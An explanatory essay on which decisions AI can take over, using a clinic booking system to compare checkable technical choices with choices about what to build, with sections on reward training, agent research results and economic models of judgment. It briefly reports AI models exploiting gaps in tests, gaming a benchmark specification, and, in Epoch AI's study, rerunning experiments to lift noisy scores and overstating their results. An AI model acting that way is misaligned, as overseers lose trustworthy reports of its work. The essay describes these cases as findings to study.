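# Which decisions AI can take over: checkable technical choices and choices about what to build

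## What separates choosing what to build from choosing how to build it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) now makes many of the decisions in writing software, from naming variables to laying out a database. A common view is that AI will take over decisions with checkable answers early, and that people will keep the decisions that depend on what somebody wants. Programming is the usual test case because AI agents already do so much of it. An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, using tools such as a file editor and a command line. *How Claude Code works*, by the AI company Anthropic, explains that the model breaks a task into steps, carries them out and adjusts to what it finds. People who give an agent a task delegate decisions to it, which means they let it make choices that were theirs to make and can take those choices back.

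*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its coding agent, summarizes the split this way: "People decide what to build, and the agent decides how to build it." It distinguishes planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) from execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write and in what language, which commands to run). The software engineer Addy Osmani, in *Earning taste and judgment*, instead draws the line by whether a skill can be graded. He argues that the durable human skill is the "ungradeable" one, which he identifies with choosing what to build and judging whether the result is any good.

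Osmani's version combines the distinction between what software does and how it does it with the distinction between decisions that have a good check and decisions that don't. The two distinctions overlap a good deal, so they are easy to confuse, but they lead to different predictions. If checkability is what matters, we should expect AI to take over some product decisions as well as engineering ones, and people to keep making some engineering decisions for a long time.

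### Ten decisions in a booking system

Suppose a medical clinic commissions software for booking appointments, and an AI agent will write most of the code. Before the first patient logs in, somebody or something has to settle questions like these:

1. Which database index to add, so that a search for free slots runs fast.
2. How to stop two patients from taking the same slot at the same moment.
3. Which statistical model to use for predicting who will miss an appointment.
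4. How to divide the code into parts, so that it stays easy to change.
5. Whether to rely on another company's calendar service or write a new one.
6. Which of two reminder texts to send.
7. How to weigh patients' waiting time against the doctor's idle time.
8. Which requests count as urgent.
9. Whether to keep a phone line for patients who do not book online.
10. Whether to take online bookings at all.

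Here "what" covers anything that patients or staff would notice, and "how" covers the rest. The line between them depends on a person's role. Software engineers have a long-standing rule that a requirements document describes what a system will do but not how. Siddiqi (1994), in *Challenging Universal Truths of Requirements Engineering*, quotes a colleague's reply that "one person's 'how' is another person's 'what.'" Sending reminders is a how for a manager who wants fewer empty slots, but it is part of the what for the programmer. The table uses the programmer's view.

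A decision is checkable when most informed people accept a test that can score its result as right or wrong, or as better or worse.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **How to build it** | Database index; preventing clashes over a slot; model for predicting missed appointments | Dividing the code into parts; relying on an outside calendar service |
| **What to build** | Wording of the reminder text | Waiting time against idle time; what counts as urgent; keeping the phone line; taking online bookings at all |

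Choosing a database index is a standard example of a checkable technical choice. An index is a separate sorted list that lets the database find Tuesday's free slots without reading every record. To choose between two indexes, the agent builds both, runs a thousand searches on each and compares the times. This task has all five properties that the AI researcher Jason Wei lists for easily verified tasks in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, many can be checked at once, the score tracks quality closely, and solutions are easy to rank by quality.

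A verifier is whatever checks a decision. For the index it is a clock; for other decisions it may be a test suite, a proof checker or a human reviewer. AI developers also rely on verifiers for training by reward, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

Dividing the code into parts is just as technical, and much harder to check. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) uses the definition of maintainability from the international standard ISO 25010, which is roughly how effectively and efficiently people can modify a system to improve it, correct it or adapt it to new needs. Nobody can observe that on the day the code is finished, because the modifications have not happened yet.

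Ordinary tests can miss code that will be hard to change. In *Needle in the Repo*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked coding systems to extend a function that adds two numbers so that it handles several types of number. Of 23 model configurations, 17 wrote a separate copy of the function for each type. Every test passed because the sums were correct, but each further type will need another copy, whereas one generic definition would have covered them all. Across the benchmark, 64 of 483 results (13.3%) passed every functional test but failed a second check on the structure of the code. That second check is a program, so an automatic verifier can capture part of what makes code easy to change, but an expert first had to decide which structure was good in each case.

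When engineers can't check a quality such as maintainability directly, they measure a proxy for it. A common one is cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths through a program. *Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI* (2026) classes it as an indicator of structural complexity, not a validated measure of maintainability. Borg and colleagues tested maintainability more directly in an experiment with 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. Some participants added a feature to a web application, with or without an AI assistant, and new developers then extended the results without AI. Whether the earlier code was written with AI help made no significant difference to how long it took to extend. The time needed for one further task is still a proxy, though, and the experiment took many hours of skilled work.

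Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, used agents in place of the later developers. They ran the same maintenance task twice, once on code that human developers had previously changed and once on code that the agent had changed itself. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they built on their own earlier work. Most of this gap came from plain errors. Two-thirds of the inherited versions already failed tests from earlier tasks, and the disadvantage disappeared where the inherited code passed all those tests and the next task still needed doing. So a test suite can settle part of what looked like a question of good design, at least for an agent that returns after one or two changes. The experiment did not test whether a person could still understand the code in five years.

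The wording of a reminder text can be tested, even though it seems to call for a feeling for people and many organisations would decide it in a meeting. In *Stating Appointment Costs in SMS Reminders Reduces Missed Hospital Appointments*, Hallsworth, Berry and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 10,111 appointments at a London hospital trust to one of four texts. Patients missed 11.1% of appointments with the existing text and 8.4% with a text stating that not attending costs the National Health Service (NHS) about £160. A second trial compared the £160 text with a vaguer one, "Not attending wastes NHS money". Patients missed 8.2% of appointments with the specific figure and 9.9% with the vaguer text.

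Nobody had to choose by taste. But each trial took three months, whereas Wei has in mind checks that take seconds. The result also settles the choice only for a clinic that has already decided to judge reminders by missed appointments. A clinic that wanted to avoid making patients feel guilty would need a different score.

Clinics have no agreed measure for deciding whether to take online bookings at all. *Investigating Patient Use and Experience of Online Appointment Booking in Primary Care* lists the hoped-for gains as less work for receptionists, more satisfied patients, saved time and perhaps fewer missed appointments. But these gains are uneven. *Digital Inequalities in the Use of eHealth Services*, a review of European studies, reports that patients with good digital skills had about eleven times the odds of booking online, and that booking rates were lower at English practices in deprived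 areas. A clinic could measure all of this and still not know whether saving an office worker ten minutes makes up for a longer wait on the phone for an eighty-year-old.

### Three reasons a decision may resist automation

"Hard to check" covers very different kinds of decisions. A decision may be hard to automate because no good check exists, because the answer depends on somebody's preferences, or because somebody has the right to choose.

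Everyone at the clinic wants code that stays easy to change, and hardly anyone minds who or what divides it into parts. But the clinic finds out only later how well a division works. If it could check this earlier and more reliably, it would have little reason to keep the decision from an agent.

Preferences are a different kind of obstacle, and double-booking shows how. Because some patients will not turn up, the clinic's software puts two patients into certain slots. It does this in two steps. A prediction model first estimates each patient's chance of attending, and attendance records later show how good the estimates were. *Bringing Precision to Pediatric Care* describes such a model with an AUC of 0.90 for remote appointments, which means that, given one patient who will miss an appointment and one who will attend, it ranks the first as the greater risk nine times in ten. A second component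 then picks the schedule with the lowest cost:

cost = *a* × patients' waiting time + *b* × doctor's idle time + *c* × doctor's overtime

Somebody has to choose the weights *a*, *b* and *c*. Suppose one schedule leaves patients waiting for 60 minutes and the doctor idle for 10, while another leaves patients waiting for 20 minutes and the doctor idle for 30, and neither involves overtime. If all minutes count the same, the second schedule is better, with a total of 50 against 70. If one of the doctor's minutes counts as much as five of a patient's, the first is better, with a total of 110 against 170. Better predictions of who will turn up do not help with this choice, because predicting an outcome means estimating how likely it is, not how much it is worth. Economists who write about AI often reserve the word "judgment" for working out what an outcome is worth.

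In practice the weights can have consequences that nobody intended. Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Overbooked and Overlooked*, studied data from a large specialty clinic whose Black patients had a higher risk of missing appointments. The standard formula placed high-risk patients in or just after the double-booked slots, and as a result Black patients waited about 30% longer than others. Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI*, compared four remedies:

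| Remedy | Remaining gap in waiting time | Loss of schedule quality |
|---|---|---|
| Make no individual predictions | None | 14% |
| Predict without socio-economic data | 10% | 4% |
| Minimise waiting for the racial group expected to wait longest | Not significant | 1% |
| Minimise waiting for the individuals expected to wait longest | 8% | 4% |

Anyone with the data can check these figures by recomputing them. The third remedy does best on the two measures taken together. But Shanklin and colleagues expect that some practitioners will be reluctant to use race in scheduling at all, and more data on waiting times would not resolve that objection, because it is about what makes a schedule fair. Changing the prediction model is also a poor remedy here, because the fault is in the objective and removing information makes the forecasts worse.

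The right to choose is also a separate matter. General practices (family doctors' clinics) in England have had to offer online booking since 2012. Since October 2025 they must also keep their online request forms open from 8am to 6:30pm on weekdays, according to the government's announcement, *Online GP appointment requests available everywhere from today* (2025). The following year's terms, in NHS England's *Changes to the GP Contract in 2026/27*, forbid any cap on the number of online requests during those hours but let each practice determine which patients are clinically urgent. An English practice therefore cannot decide the tenth question on the list, however good its reasons, but can still decide the eighth. Such rights can also be contested. The British Medical Association, the doctors' union, entered into a dispute with the government over the October change, and its *Frequently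 Asked Questions on the 1 October 2025 contract changes* focuses on safeguards that the government had agreed to put in place.

A decision can have any one of these features without the others. The layout of the practice manager's weekly report depends entirely on her taste, but asking her takes a minute, and she may be glad to let the agent pick. Judging urgency could become a matter only of who has the right to choose. Suppose that doctors agreed on what makes a request urgent, and that later records showed who had needed help that day. A program's sorting could then be checked, and it might well be better than the doctors'. Under the contract, the practice would still have the right to decide which requests are urgent, and it could delegate the sorting to the program but would not have to.

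For a clinic outside such rules, the decision whether to take online bookings at all has all three features. The full effects take years to appear, patients and staff want different things, and the owners are entitled to decide. A better test would reveal the effects sooner, but it would not settle the disagreement or change who is entitled to decide.

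## Why does AI learn checkable decisions first?

Training by reward lets a model learn a checkable decision through practice, without anyone showing it a good answer or even knowing one. When an automatic verifier computes the reward, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Developers also build rewards from people's opinions or past records, and these can cover decisions that no program can score. But a test suite can score millions of attempts for very little money.

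### One round of training

Take the problem of stopping two patients from booking the same slot at the same moment. A developer gives the model the task and writes a set of tests for it. In a common version of the method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), one round of training goes like this:

1. The model writes eight programs for the same task. They differ because a language model chooses each next piece of text partly at random.
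2. The verifier runs the tests on each program and gives it a reward of 1 if it passes them all and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose two programs pass.
3. The training software compares each program's reward with the group's average.
4. It adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what the model writes, so that the text of above-average programs becomes more likely and the text of below-average ones less likely.

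The comparison gives each program a number that researchers call its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Two rewards of 1 and six of 0 have a mean of 0.25. Their standard deviation, which measures their spread around the mean, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each passing program therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each failing one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. The adjustment to the weights is proportional to the advantage, so a passing program has three times as much effect as a failing one.

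Every piece of text in a program gets the same advantage, including parts that had nothing to do with the result. If a passing program happens to contain a pointless loop, this round makes pointless loops slightly more likely. Pointless loops turn up in failing programs too, so these accidental effects mostly cancel out, but only over many rounds and a lot of attempts.

The advantages change with the number of programs that pass:

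| Programs that pass, out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

When all eight programs pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the round. (The formula would divide zero by zero, but the software adds a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes the result zero.)

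The model learns only from tasks it sometimes gets right. If it solves a task one time in four, about 90% of groups of eight attempts contain both a pass and a failure. If it solves the task one time in a thousand, fewer than 1% of groups contain a pass, and the developer pays for the rest even though the model learns nothing from them. A pass-or-fail reward can strengthen a skill the model already shows sometimes, but it gives no information about how to succeed for the first time.

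A faulty verifier does more harm than one that gives no signal. Suppose a third program checks whether the slot is free and then books it. Two patients who ask at the same instant can both find the slot free and both get it, but the program passes if the tests only send requests one at a time. The mean reward rises to 0.375, and all three passing programs get an advantage of about +1.29. Training now reinforces the mistake as much as the two correct solutions, which it reinforces less than before. If the faulty approach is also easier to write, it may take over in later rounds. Once all eight programs use it and pass, every advantage is zero, and further practice on this task can't remove the fault. Models also learn to exploit such gaps in tests, and this problem grows with the pressure to score well.

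### Verifier's law

Wei generalises from this kind of training in what he calls verifier's law, which holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. His five conditions for easy verification all matter in the training round above. Without an agreed idea of a good solution (objective truth), there is no reward to compute. Speed and scalability determine how many attempts the model can learn from in a day. Low noise means that the advantages favour the right programs. A continuous reward, instead of a pass or a fail, lets the model learn from a group where no attempt fully succeeds but some come closer than others.

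Three of the clinic's decisions fare very differently under these conditions:

| Condition | Preventing clashes over a slot | Wording of the reminder text | Taking online bookings at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Yes: a slot has one patient or two | Only if the clinic judges texts by missed appointments | No: patients and staff want different things |
| Speed | Seconds | Three months, in the London trials | Years |
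| Scalability | Thousands of programs at once | A few texts at once, each sent to thousands of patients | One policy at a time |
| Low noise | Good, if the tests include simultaneous requests | Poor in small trials | Poor: much else changes over the same years |
| Continuous reward | Share of simulated clashes that the program prevents | Share of appointments that patients miss | No agreed score |

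The reminder text has a good test but still makes poor training material. The first London trial used roughly 2,500 appointments for each wording. With a hundred appointments per wording, chance would typically shift the difference between two texts by about four percentage points, which is more than the best text gained. One clinic doesn't have enough patients to train a model that needs thousands of scored attempts.

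People can change where a task falls in such a table. Wei points out that preparation can make checking much easier. For example, an answer key makes a mathematics competition trivial to mark, and a reviewer with good test cases doesn't have to read code line by line. The clinic could use its attendance records to build a simulation of patients and test thousands of scheduling rules overnight, though the results would be only as good as the simulation.

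In *Verifiability*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reaches a similar view by comparing AI with earlier computing. Programmers in the 1980s could automate a job if they could specify it as a fixed procedure, so typing and bookkeeping were obvious candidates. With AI, they specify an objective instead, and training searches for a neural network that meets it. Karpathy concludes that ordinary software automates what people can specify and AI automates what they can verify. He asks whether a model can "practice" the task, which requires being able to start again, make many attempts efficiently and get an automatic reward for each.

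Wei's list doesn't include being able to start again, but many decisions about what to build don't meet that condition. If the clinic closes its phone line and some elderly patients leave for another practice, reopening the line won't necessarily bring them back.

### What agents achieve with a fixed score

A verifier is also useful after training, because an agent can try something, look at the score and try again without any change to its weights. Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that he describes as a clever form of guess-and-check, which works on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven smaller ones. AlphaEvolve needs only one good answer to a given problem, whereas ordinary machine learning has to do well on cases it has not seen. The strongest recent evidence for verifier's law comes mostly from systems that use a verifier in this way, so it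 concerns what agents can do with a verifier available as much as what they learned from one in training.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which the company gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that nobody should expect real training runs to become 52 times faster. But every model faced the same task, so their results are comparable, and the improvement over eleven months is very large.

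Speeding up code is a narrow job. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents an open research problem: how to train a strong model when the only supervisor available to label its training examples is a weaker model. This stands in for the future problem of people supervising AI that is more capable than they are. The score was the "performance gap recovered":

gap recovered = (method's result − weak model's result) / (best possible result − weak model's result)

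The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the weak model scored 60% and the ceiling were 80%, a method that reached 70% would recover half the gap between them.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered 23%. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% within five days, using a combined 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. The agents proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared findings in a forum. They never saw the correct answers, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked.

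People chose the problem and designed the score. They also gave each agent a different starting direction, which helped a lot. Without that, the agents converged on a few ideas and progressed more slowly. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding data, while another worked on mathematics but failed on code. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they adapted it poorly, but the agents had been optimising a score on two small models, and the agents did succeed on that score.

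A later project, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), dealt better with this weakness. Agents were asked to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and leaking private information. For each behaviour, five agents proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on a single chip, and saw its scores on three to five tests. The overall score was a geometric mean, which is zero if a method achieves nothing on even one test. Methods that damaged the model's general abilities were disqualified, and the researchers kept back a further test that the agents never saw.

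The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the distance to a perfect score, depending on the behaviour. They also beat the untrained model on the hidden test for all ten behaviours, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues compared them with ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' methods did better, on average overtaking the best human ideas after six hours of trial and error. But the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, so the result partly measures the value of having a verifier. This is some evidence for Wei's law in this setting, but it doesn't show how the same people would have done with the same feedback.

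Mathematics has an even better verifier in proof checkers such as Lean, programs that accept a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists had used since 1999 to argue that many problems are hard. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each on three variables. Trying every combination of *n* variables takes about 2ⁿ steps, and the hypothesis held that every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* above zero. Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that the new algorithm's exponent grows like *n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*). As *n* increases, that becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of *n*, so no fixed *c* works.

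The proof came with a Lean version for a slightly weaker bound, which still refutes the hypothesis. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model discovered it, and it also has a Lean proof. Readers can rely on such a result without trusting the AI, because Lean checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it.

People still have to check that the statement in Lean means what it should. Szeider did this in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that it does. He also calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The theorem therefore changes what computer scientists can assume, but the algorithm won't help with practical problems such as scheduling appointments. Even when Lean establishes that a theorem is true,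 people have to decide whether they wanted that theorem or a faster program.

### When a good check is not enough

OpenAI's wider work in mathematics also shows that AI can't always find an answer just because the answer would be checkable. The company gave its model about 4,000 problems and published the results in 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The model solved under 10% of them, according to Fortnow's *Open No More* in Computational Complexity (2026). Solving hundreds of open problems is impressive, but a correct proof of any of the others would have been just as checkable, and the model didn't find one.

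Wei's law does not strictly conflict with this, because it covers only tasks that are "possible to solve". That qualification makes the law hard to refute, since a defender can explain any failure by saying that the problem was impossible or that AI will solve it soon. Elsewhere in the essay, Wei does predict that within the next few years AI will solve any solvable problem that meets all five conditions. But a clinic or company making plans needs to know what this year's models can do, and it can't learn that just from knowing that a task is checkable.

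Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested this point in AI research itself. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing method. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique from a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen. SDPO lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Naihin explains in *RL Training for LLM Agents on Live Task Improvement Loops* that SDPO can extract a training signal without a successful attempt, so it handles the case in which the round of eight programs gives the model nothing to learn from.

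Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% at equal training time, because its method slowed training down. The method also seems to have copied earlier work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 found nothing that helped. Both models reran nearly identical experiments, which let lucky variation raise their scores, and both overstated their results in their reports. Owen and Bye had to check the submissions by hand.

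This is a real failure on a measurable target, but the target met Wei's conditions less well than it first seems. Scoring an idea meant running a training experiment, so attempts were expensive, and the scores were noisy enough that a model could gain by repeating an attempt. In Chen and colleagues' project, by contrast, a trial took half an hour, and agents tried up to 221 methods for a single behaviour. Epoch AI's models also had to match a human invention good enough to publish, whereas the agents in the weak-to-strong project had to beat a week of tuning by two people.

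Noise and cost are only part of the explanation. Newer models that already knew about SDPO did not fully match it either. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding SDPO, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several bad results. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck, as is coming up with them.

A contest to train an image classifier as quickly as possible gives a cleaner comparison, because the check stays the same and only the model changes. The post *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not add anything new to the record-holding solution. They improved an older one, mostly by shortening the training schedule. Claude Fable introduced new changes. Scoring each entry over 200 runs reduced the effect of luck. So a good check made progress possible, but how far each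 model got depended on the ideas it could come up with.

### Progress on tasks that are hard to check

Karpathy allows that AI could get good at a decision without a verifier for it, but he doesn't count on it. He says skill at such tasks has to come from imitating human examples or from generalization, which he describes with the words "fingers crossed". He expects creative and strategic work to lag behind mathematics and code.

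Skills learned on checkable tasks could plausibly spread to other tasks, because a model uses the same weights for all of them. A model trained on programs with tests may learn to break a problem into parts and to go back to an earlier step when a result looks wrong. Those habits would also help it plan a clinic's move to online booking, even though no test can score the plan.

Models have improved at work without a clear specification. Anthropic classifies its employees' coding sessions by difficulty. In the most open-ended group, Claude succeeded in about 26% of sessions in November 2025 and in 76% by the following May. Another Claude model judges success, and the mix of tasks changes over time. Anthropic also asked models what they would do next at 129 moments when one of its researchers had followed an unhelpful direction. A Claude judge that could see how the session ended preferred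 the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best of April 2026. At 127 other moments, when the human's choice had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

Epoch AI's staff tried something similar on their own jobs. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded AI on tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects, by the standards they apply to people. The best models scored 65% on average, whereas AI had failed every task in a colleague's earlier, smaller attempt. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, still sum up the verdict on automating these jobs as "not yet". They also report that within six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy video game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic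 difficulty. These results fit the pattern that Wei and Karpathy predict, since a game ends in a clear win or loss and the player can start again at once, but a single game and a few office tasks can't establish it.

None of these results isolates the effect of practice on checkable tasks. Companies also train the same models on human writing and people's ratings, and newer models are often larger. To separate these causes, a developer would have to give one of two copies of a model extra training with automatic verifiers, then have judges who don't know which is which compare the copies' work on tasks without a verifier. If the trained copy did better, that would show that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to uncheckable ones, and that a list of uncheckable tasks is a poor guide to what AI will be unable to do.

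The evidence for the law is biased toward checkable tasks. Wei supports the law by citing AI's success on the popular tests of the past decade, nearly all of which meet his first four conditions. But a test rarely becomes popular if nobody can score it reliably. Researchers therefore have far more chances to observe progress on checkable tasks, which may explain some of the apparent gap between these tasks and uncheckable ones.

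If skills do spread widely, a model may well learn to make decisions without a verifier, but people would have no easy way to find out whether it makes them well. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) considers AI agents that do safety research and help to estimate whether the next AI system is dangerous. The agents could lead researchers to believe that a badly misaligned system is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

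## What do economic models leave for people to decide?

When AI makes one part of a decision easy, the other parts can become more or less valuable. Economists call two things complements if more of one raises the value of the other, as with printers and ink, and substitutes if it lowers that value, as with two brands of printer. If AI's work and people's decisions are complements, better AI gives people more reason to keep deciding. Three recent economic models differ on which human decisions stay valuable, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about what AI can't do.

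### Knowing what an outcome is worth

In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) model judgment, or working out what each action would be worth in each situation, as something that takes time and effort. The usual economic theory of choice under uncertainty instead assumes that people already know how much they would value each outcome, so only better predictions can help them.

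One of their examples is a bank that has to approve or refuse a card payment. AI can estimate the chance that the payment is fraudulent. Unless that chance is zero or one, the bank also has to know how bad it is to turn away an honest customer compared with paying a thief.

The model has two possible situations, which economists call states, and two actions. The safe action yields *S* in either state. The risky action yields either *R*, which is more than *S*, or *r*, which is less. Nobody knows at the start which of these it yields in a given state, and *v* is the chance that it yields *R*.

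Suppose the clinic can answer an online request with an ordinary appointment, worth 10, or with a phone call. A call is worth 20 if it suits the patient, because it saves a visit, and 0 if it doesn't. Half of the requests come from patients with a new complaint and half from patients whose old complaint has returned, but the form doesn't show which. For each kind of patient, the staff initially think there is a 0.4 chance that calls are suitable. So *S* = 10, *R* = 20, *r* = 0 and *v* = 0.4. Prediction means identifying which kind of patient sent the request, and judgment means working out what a call is worth to that kind of patient.

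- **Neither.** A call is worth 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 0 = 8 on average, so the clinic offers an appointment and gets 10.
- **Prediction alone.** AI identifies the kind of patient, but a call is still worth 8 on average for either kind. The clinic still offers an appointment and gets 10.
- **Judgment alone.** The staff know which kinds of patient calls suit, but not who sent the request. There is a 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 chance that calls suit both kinds, and then the clinic phones everyone and gets 20. If calls suit only one kind, phoning everyone gives 20 half the time and 0 the other half, which is no better than the safe 10. The average is 0.16 × 20 + 0.84 × 10 = 11.6.
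- **Both.** Whichever kind of patient the AI identifies, there is a 0.4 chance that calls suit that kind and the clinic gets 20. Otherwise it offers an appointment and gets 10. The average is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 10 = 14.

| | Without judgment | With judgment | Gain from judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without prediction** | 10 | 11.6 | 1.6 |
| **With prediction** | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| **Gain from prediction** | 0 | 2.4 | |

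Judgment and prediction are complements, so a clinic's judgment is worth more when it has good predictions, and it gains nothing from predictions if it has no judgment.

These figures treat judgment as free. In the full model it causes delay, which reduces the payoff. If the staff have a chance λ of reaching a conclusion in each period, and a payoff that arrives one period later is worth only δ times as much, the payoff shrinks by this factor:

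time factor = λ / (1 − (1 − λ)δ)

With λ = 0.5 and δ = 0.75, the factor is 0.8. A clinic with predictions then gets 0.8 × 14 = 11.2 from exercising judgment, which is still more than the 10 it would get from offering everyone an appointment. Without predictions, judgment yields at most 0.8 × 11.6 = 9.28, so the staff do better to offer everyone an appointment. In this case people exercise judgment only if they have the AI's predictions.

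Proposition 2 in Agrawal and colleagues' paper shows that prediction and judgment are complements while judgment is slow and become substitutes once it is quick enough. Their conclusion gives the opposite condition, saying that the two are generally complements as long as judgment is "not too difficult". Without predictions, quick judges find it worthwhile to think about both kinds of patient, so getting even faster can help them twice, whereas with predictions they think about only one kind and it helps them once. If an appointment were worth 12 instead of 10, the gain from prediction would fall from about 2.11 to 1.92 as staff got faster and the time factor rose from 0.95 to 1.

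A real clinic gets many more than two kinds of request. Agrawal and colleagues extend the model to many situations, of which AI can recognise only some, and speculate about who would handle each. Machines would handle the most common situations, where somebody has already worked out the best action, and those that AI can't tell apart, where nobody can do better than a fixed default. People would handle the rest, which AI can recognise but which come up too rarely for anyone to have settled on an answer. Machines could therefore take over some of the most complex tasks, which people are commonly expected to keep, because a task may be so complex that the best anyone can do is follow a simple rule.

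Suppose the clinic gets 1,000 requests, of which 700 are common, 200 are recognisable but unusual, and 100 are impossible to classify. With the numbers above, each common request is worth 14, each unusual one 11.2 because staff spend time judging it, and each of the rest 10. If better AI makes 50 of the unclassifiable requests recognisable, the staff have 50 more cases to judge and the clinic gains 50 × 1.2 = 60. But if somebody records the staff's conclusions about the 200 unusual requests and programs them into the system, the clinic gains 200 × 2.8 = 560. Better prediction can bring people new work, but it also gives their employer a chance to study and automate that work.

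Agrawal and colleagues assume, as they state in a footnote, that only humans can exercise judgment, so their model isn't evidence that people are better at it than AI. Their reason is that AI had no way to work out what people want, beyond simple experiments in closed settings. They presented the work in 2017, when it was reasonable to describe recent progress in AI as progress in prediction. The assumption is weaker now that an agent can read a clinic's complaints, send its patients a questionnaire and estimate what a phone call is worth to each group, though how good such estimates are is an empirical question.

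### Noticing what is worth improving

The clinic can choose between a call and an appointment only because somebody noticed that calls were an option. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) use the term "opportunity judgment" for the ability to notice that something is worth starting or improving. They use "payoff judgment" for the ability in their earlier model, which is knowing the best action once the situation is known.

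In the new model, a person improves a piece of work one step at a time. At each step the person spots something to improve with probability *g*. If they spot nothing, the work ends. Each improvement has a net value *M*, which is what it adds minus the cost of the effort. The expected value of the whole process is *V*:

*V* = *g*(*M* + *V*)

With probability *g*, the person gains *M* and is then back at the start, with *V* still to come. Solving for *V* gives:

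*V* = *gM* / (1 − *g*)

The fraction *g*/(1 − *g*) is the average number of improvements, which is 1 if *g* is 0.5 and 9 if *g* is 0.9. Now suppose the clinic gets a coding agent that makes changes to the booking system much cheaper, so that *M* doubles from 10 to 20:

| | *V* when *M* = 10 | *V* when *M* = 20 | Gain from the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***g* = 0.5** | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| ***g* = 0.9** | 90 | 180 | 90 |

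A manager who soon runs out of ideas gains 10 from the tool, while one who keeps noticing problems, such as patients who mistype their date of birth or never see the confirmation, gains 90.

In this model, opportunity judgment always complements the tool. By definition, a tool makes success at least as likely and costs no higher for the same effort, with some improvement overall. A person would therefore be better off even if they worked as before, and may gain more by adjusting. People do adjust, by putting less effort into each improvement. So *M* always rises, and someone who spots more opportunities benefits from that rise more often.

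Payoff judgment works differently, because it affects *M* itself:

*M* = *p* × *a* × *D* − cost of effort

Here *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, *a* is the chance that the person knows how to use the success, and *D* is the value of a success that is put to use. In the example, a doctor uses an AI tool for diagnosis. The tool makes diagnoses more accurate even though the doctor puts in less effort, but a correct diagnosis is worth little to a doctor who doesn't know how to treat the disease. In this case, the tool and payoff judgment are complements.

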